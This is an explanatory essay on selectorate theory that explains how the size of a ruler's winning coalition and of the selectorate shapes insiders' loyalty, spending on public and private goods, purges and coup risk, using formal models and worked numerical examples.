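# Selectorate theory and the loyalty of very small winning coalitions

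## The theory's basic ideas and the question about small ruling groups

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how leaders stay in office and how they use public money to do so. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it from the 1990s onwards. They describe any political system by two numbers, the number of people who have some say in choosing the leader and the number of those people whose support the leader needs. From these they derive how much a government spends on the general welfare, how much the leader can pocket and how hard the leader is to remove. They apply the same reasoning to democracies, monarchies and dictatorships, and have since extended it to companies. The theory's best-known conclusion is that a leader who depends on few supporters, and can replace them from a large pool, keeps their support cheaply and tends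 to stay in office for a long time.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of selectorate theory by Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, points out that scholars of authoritarian politics were already using the concept of a selectorate before the theory existed. Four scholars then made it one half of a formal model. Two articles in 1999 applied their approach to policy failure and to the question of why democracies seldom fight one another. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), set out a general model of leaders, supporters and spending. The full statement came in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which starts from the puzzle that leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption and war stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold the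 theory for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a transcript of a talk published by Harvard Growth Lab, they mention a second edition of the book with a new chapter arguing that democracy is not fragile.

### Who chooses and who matters

The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and whom a leader could bring into the ruling group. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose backing the leader needs to stay in power. S and W stand for the selectorate and the winning coalition, and also for their sizes. An insider is a member of the current winning coalition. A challenger is a rival who offers insiders rewards for deserting the leader. In the 2002 model, he must both pull away enough insiders to leave the leader with fewer than W and gather at least W supporters of his own. Residents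 with no say are the disenfranchised. *The Dictator's Handbook* calls insiders "essentials" and the wider selectorate "interchangeables".

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of selectorates and winning coalitions. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, 197 barons and the pope had to settle on one of three candidates for the throne, and those 198 were the whole selectorate. In the United States the selectorate is the enfranchised citizenry, and Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43 percent or so who voted for him, or perhaps only as many of them as it took to pass George Bush's 38 percent. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage and so, on paper, a huge selectorate, but Saddam's survival depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

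The Soviet Union is a harder case. The 2001 essay puts nearly the entire electorate into the Soviet selectorate, because almost any citizen had a chance, however tiny, of rising to prominence, and the leadership could therefore replace any disloyal insider. The 2002 article limits the selectorate of a single-party system to people whose position, such as party membership, lets them aspire to make and break leaders, which would be a much smaller group. The two passages reflect different ideas, having a say in the choice and being a possible replacement. These usually go together, but in a dictatorship a person can have one without the other. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues more generally that both concepts are of doubtful use where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or count for little. For the question of loyalty, being a possible replacement is the idea that matters, because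 insiders fear the number of people who could take their place.

### Private goods, public goods and 1,000 dollars

A leader can spend revenue on private goods and public goods. Private goods go only to insiders and include money, posts, state-granted monopolies and, in a country with shortages, access to hard-currency shops. Public goods, such as security, property rights and the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Whatever is left is the leader's surplus, which can go into a Swiss bank account or a favourite project.

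The authors illustrate the choice between private and public goods with an example. Suppose the leader has 1,000 dollars, and spending it all on a public good would give every person in society a benefit worth 20 dollars. If the leader needs 10 supporters, the same money would give each of them 100 dollars in private goods, which they prefer. If the leader needs 100 supporters, each would get only 10 dollars in private goods, so they prefer the public good.

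Two things follow from these figures, though the authors do not state them. Since 1,000 divided by 20 is 50, coalitions of fewer than 50 supporters prefer cash and those of more than 50 prefer the public good. The number of people outside the coalition does not affect the choice. In a country of 10,000, the public good would cost 1,000 dollars and be worth 200,000 in total, but a coalition of 10 would still do better to take the cash.

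In the example the leader buys either public or private goods, but in the full model the leader buys some of each, and the mix shifts toward public goods as W grows. Most real policies mix the two as well. A defence contract protects everyone and enriches the contractor, by an amount that depends on whether the government invites open bids or picks a crony. Selectorate theorists also cite Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. Many governments there made farmers sell to a state board at a low fixed price, then handed out cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, while the subsidies could go to chosen ones.

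Bueno de Mesquita's favourite illustration is Leopold II, who ruled Belgium and the Congo Free State at the same time. In his telling, Leopold depended on a fairly large coalition in Belgium and promoted laws that protected women and banned child labour. In the Congo he depended on about 200 Europeans in a private force, the Force Publique, and demanded that they raise revenue from ivory and rubber by whatever means they liked. Millions died as a result. Bueno de Mesquita argues that because the ruler was the same, the difference must lie in the institutions. Colonial racism is an obvious rival explanation, and he replies that Mobutu, a later dictator who was himself Congolese, governed the Congo in much the same way. The two cases are only suggestive evidence.

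Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, question the theory's assumption that every member of the selectorate wants the same things, which implies that only the size of the coalition matters. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, China and Vietnam, where narrow elites presided over fast growth, and argue that who sits in the coalition matters at least as much as how many members it has. The assumption also affects the theory's account of loyalty, because insiders who all want the same things could disagree only about their shares.

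### Four kinds of regime

Combinations of small and large W and S correspond roughly to familiar types of regime. A large W with a small S is impossible because the coalition is part of the selectorate.

| Regime | W | S | Who is in the selectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with rigged mass elections | small | large | nearly every adult citizen |
| Monarchy | small | small | nobles and others with a claim to be heard |
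| Military junta | small | small | officers of sufficient rank |
| Democracy | large | large | enfranchised citizens |

W and S vary by degree and are not meant as new names for old regime types, and two democracies can differ a good deal. In a parliamentary system with single-member districts, a prime minister needs half the legislators, each of whom needs at most half the voters in a district, so a quarter of the voters can be enough. In India, where village patrons and other local leaders can deliver blocs of votes, the number of people a government has to satisfy is smaller still. By the theory's own index, coalition size and democracy correlate almost perfectly (0.9995) at the extremes of either scale but only at 0.63 in between. The theory treats independent courts and a free press as results of large coalitions, so they are not part of the definition.

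Leaders, outsiders and insiders would choose different rows of the table. A leader does best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, which is the theory's explanation for why dictators give everyone a vote and then rig the count. Universal suffrage signals that almost anyone could, with a very low probability, end up in the coalition. People outside the coalition live on public goods alone and want the coalition to be as large as possible. Insiders would rather live in a monarchy, a junta or a democracy than in a rigged-election autocracy. This looks odd at first, because the theory predicts that insiders are most loyal in a rigged-election autocracy.

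### Loyalty as a price

The theory's definition of loyalty resolves the oddity. An insider is more loyal the less the leader has to pay to keep him from leaving, so a more loyal insider receives less.

Supporters accept less from a leader because they doubt their future under a challenger. A challenger can promise to spend the whole treasury on the people who bring him to power, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards, since once in office he will choose the supporters who suit him best from the whole selectorate. A defector from the old leader's coalition then has a chance of only W/S of a lasting place in the new one. If a leader needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 20, that chance is one half. If the selectorate has 10,000 members, it is one in a thousand, and the defector is in effect swapping a steady income for a single payment. The leader can therefore offer his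 supporters less than the challenger does and still keep them. This tendency to stay is known as the loyalty norm, and the formal model gives how much less the leader can pay.

The 2002 model includes devotion under the term affinity, which covers anything a supporter might like about a leader, from personal friendship to shared ideology. Affinity determines which people a leader prefers to have around, but the analysis focuses on the case where it is very small, so hardly anyone stays out of fondness. An insider may detest the leader and still be perfectly loyal. But if his odds of inclusion under a challenger improved enough, or the payments stopped, nothing in the model would keep him from defecting.

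### Three meanings of "durable"

When people say that a small ruling group is durable, they may mean that the leader lasts, that individual insiders keep their places, or that the group stays united. A regime can have one of these without the others.

The authors' claims are mainly about the leader. They report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long on average as democrats, and that those who survive the first few years often rule until old age or illness removes them. The 2002 model does not quite produce that result by itself. In its equilibrium, the leader matches the challenger's best offer in every round and never loses office, whatever the values of W and S. To explain differences in tenure, the authors add the hypothesis that a leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate has more surplus to spend on supporters in a crisis. This is plausible, but they present it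 as speculation.

The insider's position is less comfortable. In the 2002 model, he is safe as long as the leader is, because the leader knows her natural supporters from the start and keeps choosing them. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors concede that in reality this knowledge takes years to acquire, and that an autocrat's coalition is relatively unstable until then. Their later work includes this learning period. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita describes a leader who reshuffles the coalition over time, keeping people who prove reliable and removing the others, sometimes sending them to prison camps. Insiders who survive several rounds grow more confident of surviving the next and accept lower pay, so the leader becomes more secure, but many of the original insiders are removed along the way. Overpaying insiders may also make them nervous. If it continues, they may conclude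 that a purge (the leader's removal of insiders) is coming and plot a coup before it happens.

A ruling group's unity is also distinct from its leader's survival. A junta may depose its president and go on ruling with the same officers. Rulers also survive splits by crushing one half of the coalition with the help of the other. The 2002 model explains little about unity because its insiders never bargain with one another or form factions. Each only chooses between the leader and the challenger. Gallagher and Hanson distinguish survival from resilience, the ability to adapt and grow stronger, which they see in China and Vietnam but not in North Korea or Cuba. A ruling group can evidently stay united for decades without being resilient in their sense.

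### The fragmentation argument

The fragmentation argument holds that a small group with concentrated power will split or turn on itself and so lose that power. Its premises vary, but the idea is familiar from the history of juntas. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose view *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* summarises, held that military dictatorships are shorter-lived than single-party ones because some generals regard their political role as temporary while others want to keep power for good, and all of them want to protect the unity of the armed forces. Selectorate theory seems to point the other way. According to *The Logic of Political Survival*, "Leaders survive longest when they depend on a small coalition and a large selectorate". If that is right, a dozen people who rule a country of millions should be about the hardest group in politics to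 break up, provided the selectorate is also large. Twelve officers drawn from a possible thirty each have a 0.4 chance of a place under a new leader, so the loyalty norm among them is weak. If the ruler could replace the twelve from among 12 million citizens, each would have a one-in-a-million chance, and the norm would be much stronger. A junta that falls apart is therefore consistent with the theory, which would attribute the collapse to the small selectorate, while Geddes attributes it to the generals' disagreement. The two accounts conflict most over a small clique with a vast pool of replacements, but even there they may be addressing different questions, since the theory mainly predicts how long the leader lasts and the fragmentation argument is about whether the group holds together.

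## The formal model: why insiders stay with the leader

The claim that a dozen rulers are hard to break up when millions of people could replace them rests on a game that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2002. They used it to calculate how much a leader must pay to keep her insiders, and so how much of the country's revenue she can keep for herself.

### One round of the game

A leader, a challenger and the S members of the selectorate play a game with infinitely many rounds. The government has the same revenue, R, in every round. The leader moves first. She names her coalition, announces how much she will spend on public goods and how much each insider will receive in private goods, and keeps the rest. After seeing her offer, the challenger names his own coalition, which can include some of her insiders, and promises its members a mix of public and private goods. Neither can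 promise more than R. Every member of the selectorate then chooses between the two simultaneously. The winner pays out as promised, the loser leaves politics for good, and the winner faces a new challenger in the next round.

The model's rule for removing a leader is a constructive vote of no confidence, in which a challenger must both break her coalition and assemble his own. Suppose that W is 12 and the leader has exactly twelve insiders. The challenger needs only one of them to defect, with no conspiracy among insiders, because she cannot survive on eleven. He can fill his other eleven places with outsiders, who get no private goods from her and are happy to take his.

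A thirteenth insider would not make her safer. The challenger has to recruit twelve people in any case, and he would take two of them from her side instead of one. He would have to recruit more than twelve only if she had at least 24, and in the model so large a coalition costs her more than it saves. She therefore keeps exactly W. If the challenger could topple her without assembling W supporters of his own, she would keep some spare ones, but W and S would still affect her spending in much the same way.

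### Why the challenger cannot promise a lasting place

The leader's advantage comes from what people do not yet know about her rival. Each member of the selectorate has some affinity for the leader and some for the challenger. Everybody knows how the members rank in their affinity for the leader, because she is already in office. Nobody, including the challenger, knows the ranking for him until he has won, and in the model every possible ranking is equally likely. Once he is in office the ranking becomes known, and he rebuilds his coalition from the W people who like him best, since they are the hardest for the next challenger to lure away. Someone who helped him win is no more likely than anyone else to be among them, so their chance is W/S, the ratio in the loyalty norm. His early backers also cannot commit to supporting him after they find out how little affinity they have for him.

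If affinity is assumed to be very small, any group of W people can serve as the coalition, as long as the same people appear in it every round. Twelve insiders drawn from a selectorate of thirty could be any of 86,493,225 groups. The leader does best with the twelve who like her most, and the model focuses on that case, but she would lose almost nothing with another twelve. An insider is secure mainly because everyone expects him to be an insider in the next round too.

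The model also uses a Markov perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by deviating and everyone responds only to the present situation, ignoring how it came about. A challenger therefore cannot earn a reputation for rewarding his early backers, and insiders cannot agree to punish a colleague who defects or a leader who cheats. Ignoring the past also implies that a successful challenger, once in office, pays exactly what the old leader paid. Repeated games in which players remember the past usually have many equilibria, so a group with a long shared history might behave in ways that this model excludes.

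### The price of loyalty

The price is easiest to see if we leave out public goods and assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to an insider as the last. Let m be the total that the leader pays her insiders in each round, and let W be at most about half of S. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the value of next round's money relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar in every round, starting with this one, is worth 10 dollars now.

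An insider who stays receives m/W in every round, which is worth m/(W(1−δ)) in all. If he defects and the challenger wins, he receives R/W once, because the challenger offers the whole treasury. After that he has a W/S chance of drawing m/W in every later round, which is worth δm/(S(1−δ)). He stays if

m/(W(1−δ)) ≥ R/W + δm/(S(1−δ)).

The leader pays the smallest m that satisfies this condition. Rearranging gives the share of revenue she must spend:

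m/R = (1−δ)/(1−δW/S).

The authors do not give this simplified formula, but it follows from their general condition. The table shows the share for several values of W/S and δ.

| W/S | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| near 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

In an example with twelve insiders, revenue of 120 million dollars a round and δ at 0.9, the challenger can offer each defector 10 million dollars. If the leader could draw replacements from 12 million citizens, she would need to pay each insider about 1 million a round. Staying would then be worth 10 million in total to an insider, and defecting would be worth the same 10 million plus about nine dollars for the one-in-a-million chance of a lasting place with the challenger. If the twelve were officers drawn from a pool of thirty, each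 would have a 0.4 chance of a lasting place with the challenger, and the leader would have to pay him about 1.56 million a round. That is over 50 percent more, but she would still keep 84 percent of the revenue.

That gap is smaller than one might expect from the contrast between 0.4 and one in a million, because most of the saving from a large selectorate comes from the first reductions in W/S. With δ at 0.9, cutting W/S from a half to a hundredth lowers the price from 18.2 to 10.1 percent of revenue, and cutting it further to almost zero saves only another tenth of a percentage point. In this simplified case, a ruler with a hundred possible replacements for each insider gains practically nothing from having a million.

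If an insider thinks his chance of a lasting place with the challenger is above W/S, the price of his loyalty rises quickly. Because the authors assume that the leader pays every insider the same, an insider who was 90 percent sure of a lasting place would force her to spend 52.6 percent of revenue at δ = 0.9, and one who was certain would force her to spend all of it. Such confidence is easy to imagine in a group of twelve who have worked together for years, when the challenger is one of them. The 2002 game rules it out, because nobody knows the challenger's affinities in advance, although the authors say that their book manuscript tries other assumptions. In very small coalitions, a large S may therefore do little to help a leader whose insiders trust one another.

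### Patient insiders are cheaper

Patience affects the price much more than W/S does. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the price by 40 points or more in every row of the table. A challenger can offer more in the present round, because he can hand out the whole treasury, but in every later round the leader can offer a certain income and he can offer only a chance of one. The more an insider cares about later rounds, the less the leader has to pay now. Patient citizens therefore receive less from their government in this model, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "patience is not a virtue". They point out that this runs against much of the literature on cooperation, in which patience helps people to reach good outcomes.

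When W/S is close to zero, the price is (1−δ)R, which is the interest on the challenger's bribe. To an insider with δ = 0.9, a 10 million dollar bribe is worth the same as a steady income of 1 million a round, so the leader has to offer 1 million a round.

The result depends heavily on the size of the bribe. The model fixes it at one round's revenue but leaves the length of a round undefined. If δ is 0.9 over a year and the challenger can hand out a year's revenue before he reorganises his coalition, the leader pays insiders 10 percent of revenue. If he can hand out only a month's, the same patience gives a monthly δ of about 0.991, and she pays less than 1 percent. A real challenger might also have more than current revenue to offer. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita describes the offer as an invitation to "rob the palace blind", and a palace can hold many years' savings.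 If the loot were worth five years' revenue, the leader would have to spend half her income on insiders every year. At ten years' revenue, she would have to spend all of it.

Anything that makes future payments less likely has the same effect as impatience. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) apply the idea to leaders' health. When a leader falls ill, her supporters doubt that she will be there to pay them, and they may join a coup or just fail to defend her against a mass movement. Under the simplified condition, with W/S close to zero and δ at 0.9, the leader normally pays 10 percent of revenue. If there is an even chance that she will die before the next round, she has to pay 55 percent this round to keep her insiders. If her death is certain, she has to pay everything, because her insiders will have to take their chances with a new ruler whatever they do.

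### What public goods change

In the full model the leader also provides public goods, and insiders may value extra money less the more they have. Leaving out the tiny affinity term, the authors' condition is

(1−δW/S) v(m) = (1−δ) v(R) + δ(1−W/S) u(m).

Here v(m) is what an insider gets when the leader spends m on the best mix of goods for a coalition of W, and u(m) is the part of that benefit that outsiders also enjoy. The simplified condition lacks the last term, which accounts for the public goods, such as security and roads, that a defector still has if he loses his place under the challenger. These goods make exclusion hurt him less. If the leader provided no public goods, u would be zero and the condition would match the simplified one. If she provided only public goods, u would equal v, exclusion would not hurt a defector, and she would have to spend all her revenue to keep her supporters.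 Loyalty in the model therefore depends on private goods as well as on W/S.

The model predicts how each quantity affects the leader's spending and everyone else's welfare when W is at most about half of S.

| Increase in | Leader's total spending | Insiders' welfare | Outsiders' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition size, W | rises | falls, then rises | rises |
| Selectorate size, S | falls | falls | falls |
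| Revenue, R | rises | rises | rises |
| Patience, δ | falls | falls | falls |

The leader spends more when W grows because a defector then has a better chance of a place in the next coalition. The defector also loses less if he is left out, because public goods make up more of the spending.

Loyalty can cost the leader even less if money has diminishing returns. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) measures an insider's benefit as the square root of the amount received, so four times the money is worth only twice as much. With private goods alone, δ at 0.9 and W/S near zero, the leader's price would then drop from 10 percent of revenue to 1 percent, because one huge payment is worth far less to an insider than many moderate ones. This assumes that an insider has to spend his bribe at once. If he could put it in a bank and live on the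 interest, the price would go back to about 10 percent, so the table above is probably the safer guide.

### How many colleagues an insider wants

The leader always wants a smaller coalition and outsiders always want a larger one, but an insider's preference depends on the coalition's current size. The 2002 article plots an insider's welfare for a selectorate of 1,000 with δ at 0.9. As a very small coalition grows, his welfare falls to a low point and then rises slowly. In a similar example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, the low point comes at a coalition of 377. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita compares the curve to the Nike logo.

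Adding a member to the coalition has two opposing effects on the other insiders. The newcomer takes a share of the private goods, which leaves less for them, but he also raises W/S, which weakens the loyalty norm and forces the leader to spend more on everyone. In a small coalition, the first effect is larger. If twelve insiders each receive 1 million dollars and have 12 million possible replacements, three newcomers would cut everyone's pay by 20 percent. If the twelve are officers drawn from a group of thirty, three newcomers would cut it by only 7 percent, because the leader would have to raise her total spending. Members of a junta therefore have less reason to keep their circle closed than the clients of a dictator with a very large selectorate.

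Whether welfare rises again as the coalition grows depends on the details of the model. If there are only private goods, δ is 0.9 and every dollar is worth the same, welfare keeps falling until the coalition is half the selectorate. With the square-root measure, it starts rising when the coalition is about 37 percent of the selectorate. The authors acknowledge that the result depends on such conditions, and use it to explain the decline of monarchies. At first the king and his court agree on keeping the court small. If it grows beyond the turning point, the courtiers begin to want it larger still, since that would make the king work harder for them, and only the king still wants it small.

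Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that insiders in a small coalition usually oppose purges because they do not know their exact position in the leader's favour. Each insider would gain from having fewer colleagues, so he would welcome a purge that he was sure to survive. But an insider who knew that he ranked last would defect at the first sign of a purge. The leader therefore has a strong incentive to tell all her insiders that they are favourites, which gives them good reason not to believe her.

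Suppose the leader keeps a random half of her insiders. If her total spending stayed the same, each insider would have a half chance of doubling his income and would break even on average. But a smaller W strengthens the loyalty norm, so she spends less in total on those who remain. The insiders therefore lose on average, even if those she drops lose only their income and do not go to prison.

A leader who wants a purge has to carry it out before her insiders can react. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he gathered the government's leading figures, announced a probably fictional plot and read out 68 names one at a time. Those he named had to leave the room, some under armed guard, and 22 were later executed. Those still in the room cheered once they understood they were safe.

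### When more than half must agree

The results so far apply when W is at most about half of S. When W is larger, the model has a different solution, called the blocking equilibrium. The challenger then needs so many supporters that the leader can stop him by keeping a minority of S−W+1 people. This leaves the challenger at most W−1, one fewer than he needs.

If a council of twelve needs nine votes to install a new chair, the sitting chair is safe as long as four members stay loyal. In the simplified case with δ at 0.9, she pays those four a total of about 6 percent of revenue. If six votes were enough to install a rival, she would have to keep six members loyal and pay them 18 percent. If the vote had to be unanimous, she would need only one loyal member.

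The effects of W and S are therefore reversed. Raising W lets the leader stay in power with fewer supporters, spend less and rely more on private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that such systems are rare because members of the selectorate would resist a change that weakened their hold on the leader. A small committee that requires broad agreement to replace its chair may appear to have a large winning coalition even though the chair depends on very few people.

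### From cheap loyalty to long tenure

The leader survives every round in both equilibria, so W and S affect only how much she pays. A leader who pays 90 percent of revenue is as safe as one who pays 10 percent. The prediction of long tenure therefore depends on the added hypothesis that surplus helps in a crisis. By 2008 this had become a working assumption. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call the leader's surplus a "convenient metric of leader survival", although leaders always survive in that model too.

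In the simplified case with δ at 0.9, a leader with a vast selectorate could increase her insiders' pay tenfold in a crisis before running out of revenue, and the leader of the twelve officers drawn from thirty could increase it 6.4 times. This ranking fits the theory, but few crises would use up either leader's revenue. The difference would be more likely to decide who survives if insiders were impatient. With δ at 0.5, the two leaders could raise pay by factors of only 2 and 1.6.

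The leader's surplus is also what a rival hopes to win. In the model this does not endanger the leader, because exactly one challenger appears in each round, however much the office is worth. In a real country a larger surplus might attract more challengers, or more determined ones, and the model cannot show whether this would outweigh the protection the money buys. The link between a small coalition and a long tenure must therefore rest on evidence from actual rulers.

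### New rulers and established ones

The authors also infer that a new autocrat's coalition is unstable. The game does not show this, because in it everyone learns the new leader's affinities at once, not over years. The authors expect the danger to pass as the surviving insiders grow confident of their places. A leader with a large coalition sees no such improvement, because she holds it together with public goods, which give her little advantage over a rival.

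The loyalty condition shows why the start of a reign is so dangerous for a leader. Until a new leader knows whom he wants in his coalition, an insider's chance of a lasting place with him is W/S, the same as with the next challenger. The leader has no advantage over the challenger and must spend everything he has to keep insiders loyal. The same is true of a leader whom everyone expects to die soon, so loyalty costs the most at the start and end of a reign.

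In *Political Life Cycles* (2026), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita model this slow learning separately. They assume that a new leader likes only some of the people in her coalition and does not know which. In each round she has a fixed chance of identifying each insider she does not like, and she replaces everyone she identifies. Until then neither side reveals much, because the leader assures all of them that she likes them and they all try to please her. They mention Fidel Castro as an example. Of the 21 ministers he appointed in 1959, two were gone by the end of that year and four more by the end of 1960.

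An insider's risk of removal falls as the leader removes the people she does not like. Suppose that she likes half of her original coalition and has a 30 percent chance per round of recognising each person she does not like. By the model's formula, the average insider then has a 15 percent risk of losing his place in the first round, about 4 percent after five rounds and less than 1 percent after ten. By then the leader has removed nearly half of her original coalition. If the risk instead stayed at 15 percent, with δ at 0.9 and a very large selectorate, the simplified loyalty condition would require her to pay her coalition 23.5 percent of revenue rather than 10 percent.

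Unlike leaders in the 2002 model, leaders in this one can fall. In each round a random event makes the insiders more or less dissatisfied, and they depose the leader if their dissatisfaction outweighs what they expect to gain by keeping her. They expect to gain more as their places become safer. The leader responds by cutting their rewards, but not by enough to cancel the whole gain, so she both pays less and survives more often. Melnick and colleagues thus prove a version of what the 2002 article only inferred, that a leader's risk of removal falls with time in office.

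The proof does not extend to the effect of the selectorate's size. In the 2026 model, insiders who depose their leader receive a fixed payoff, which does not depend on how many people could replace them. The model therefore explains why established rulers are safer than new ones, but not why a ruler who can choose new insiders from millions of people should be safer than one who can choose from thirty. The insiders also always agree on whether to depose the leader, because none of them knows whether she likes him and all of them face the same risks and react to the same events. Other models allow some insiders to move against the rest.

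## Models in which leaders drop insiders or insiders take over

In the 2002 game, an insider keeps his place as long as the leader lasts, and he can only follow her or a challenger. Real rulers purge their supporters, and real insiders try to take power themselves or gang up on a colleague. Other models allow for these actions, and most of them make a small coalition look less secure than the 2002 game does, though the insiders are often in more danger than the leader.

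### When insiders doubt the leader too

The loyalty norm exists because insiders are sure the leader will keep them in the coalition and unsure whether a challenger would. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) removes this difference by modeling a leader who has no settled preferences about whom she wants around her. She is therefore always in the position of a new ruler and has to match the challenger's offer of the whole treasury.

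Zeilberger argues that an established ruler can fall back into this position. Insiders have little reason to count on keeping their places when the ruler purges often, as Stalin and Mao did, or when they fight among themselves. On the Derg, the council that ruled Ethiopia in the 1970s, the winners of one factional struggle soon lost the next, and by the end of the decade nearly all of its chief founders had fallen. A ruler may also lose the advantage just by looking weak. Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt for three decades, but in early 2011 his supporters stopped thinking they were safer with him than without him in less than a month.

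In Zeilberger's numerical example, all 10,000 residents belong to the selectorate, the leader needs 300 of them, and δ is 0.55. People value public and private goods by the square root of the amount of each, and more public goods bring in more tax. If the leader's promise is safe, she provides 352 units of public goods, gives each insider 43 units of private goods and keeps a surplus of 20,780. If it is not, she provides 602 units of public goods, gives each insider 52 units of private goods and keeps nothing. These results fit Zeilberger's equations only if δ is 0.5 and the tax rate is 0.55, so Zeilberger seems to have swapped the two values. With the stated values, the surplus would be about 19,400, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.

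The effect is strongest in small coalitions. With the values that reproduce her figures, a safe promise is worth about 28,000, or a third of revenue, to a leader who needs 30 supporters. To a leader who needs 3,000, it is worth only 4,100, or 3 percent of revenue. An insider among 3,000 risks less by leaving because he has a 30 percent chance of a place with any challenger. He also gets most of his benefit from public goods, which he would receive even outside the coalition. An insider among 30 has almost no chance of a place with anyone else and benefits mainly from private goods, so his beliefs about his future with the present leader matter a great deal.

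Zeilberger treats her two cases as extremes, with most regimes somewhere in between. Under the simplified condition, with private goods only and W/S near zero, if each insider has a chance c of losing his place in every round, the leader has to spend 1−δ(1−c) of her revenue. At δ = 0.9, that is 10 percent when places are safe, 19 percent when one insider in ten loses his place each round and 55 percent when half of them do. Occasional purges therefore cost a leader a moderate part of her surplus, and only a ruler who replaced practically everyone in every round would lose all of it.

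Zeilberger also infers that insiders may tolerate purges, or even stir up trouble in their own ranks, because a leader whose promises are doubtful has to pay more to those who remain. In the simplified case, this holds only for some insiders. The twelve insiders each receive 1 million dollars out of revenue of 120 million. If one in ten loses his place each round and an outsider replaces him, the leader must pay 1.9 million apiece. But an insider's expected total is still 10 million, the size of the challenger's bribe, because he expects to collect the higher pay for fewer rounds. The extra money in effect goes to the newcomers. An insider gains from instability only if he is less likely than his colleagues to be dismissed, and he loses if dismissal means prison.

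Zeilberger admits that one of her model's predictions fits history poorly. In the model, the leader provides more public goods when insiders feel insecure, but neither Stalin nor Idi Amin in Uganda did so. One of her explanations is that such rulers had weakened every possible challenger. This is a serious qualification, because her model assumes that a rival with a whole treasury to promise appears in every round. A purge harsh enough to make insiders doubt the leader may also leave no rival able to make them an offer.

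### An insider who wants the leader's place

An insider can also try to become leader himself. Zeilberger sets this possibility aside, remarking that it depends mainly on the insider's chance of success. The simplified condition roughly indicates how large that chance has to be.

Suppose that he succeeds with probability p. If he stays loyal, he receives m/W in every round. If he succeeds, he receives the leader's surplus, R−m, in every round, and if he fails he loses his income and nothing else. He tries when

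p > m/(W(R−m)).

When W/S is near zero, m is (1−δ)R and the threshold is about (1−δ)/(δW). At δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.1 percent for a coalition of ten and 3.7 percent for a coalition of three.

These thresholds are very low because the leader can buy loyalty cheaply. With twelve insiders and 12 million possible replacements, she keeps 108 million dollars a round and pays each insider 1 million, so one chance in 108 of taking over is enough to tempt him. Where the twelve are officers drawn from thirty, she pays each 1.56 million and keeps 101 million, and the threshold rises to one in 65. A large selectorate therefore makes insiders less willing to follow a rival but more eager to seize power themselves. Patience has the same effects. With 12 million possible replacements, an insider would need one chance in twelve at δ = 0.5, but only about one in 1,200 at δ = 0.99.

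Other versions of the theory give different numbers. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), a review of the field, presents selectorate theory as a one-round game in which the challenger pays only the supporters he finally keeps. The leader then has to pay each insider only R/S, which is ten dollars in the example with 12 million citizens, and any real chance of taking her place would be worth more. If a usurper also has to hand out the whole treasury in his first round to the people who helped him, the threshold rises only a little, from 1.1 to 1.2 percent for a coalition of ten and from 3.7 to 4.1 percent for a coalition of three.

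Punishment raises the threshold much more. In the example with 12 million citizens, a safe place in the coalition is worth 10 million dollars in total and the leader's place 1,080 million. If failure also costs the insider his freedom, his life or something else he values at F million, he tries to take over only when his chance of success, p, exceeds (10+F)/(1,080+F). With F at 100, the threshold is 9.3 percent. If he would lose his life and values it as highly as the leader's place, he needs slightly better than an even chance.

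The threat of punishment deters only people who expect to escape it by staying loyal. If an insider thinks there is an even chance that the leader will soon purge him and punish him as severely as a failed plotter, the minimum chance of success he needs to join a plot falls by half, from 9.3 to 4.7 percent. If he is certain of it, any chance of success is enough. A reputation for killing plotters makes a ruler safer, but he loses much of that protection if he also kills loyal people.

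An insider who needs his colleagues' support to take over faces the same obstacle as an outsider, because they cannot be sure that he would keep them. *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* (Gilli and Li, 2019) builds this doubt into a model of coups. Its insiders can always remove the dictator, but the next dictator chooses a new group at random, so each insider's chance of staying in it is no greater than the group's share of the population. The low thresholds become dangerous when an insider can act with people he already commands, as the head of a palace guard might. They are also dangerous when a few close colleagues trust him, since in a coalition of three he needs only one other member for a majority.

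### Coups, revolts and purges in the extended theory

*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) extends selectorate theory by adding coups and mass uprisings to the everyday competition between leader and challenger. It also adds sudden declines in the leader's health, the economy or government revenue. In the model, the leader can respond by purging insiders, democratising, or spending more on public or private goods. The main result is that a rise in one risk of removal increases the others.

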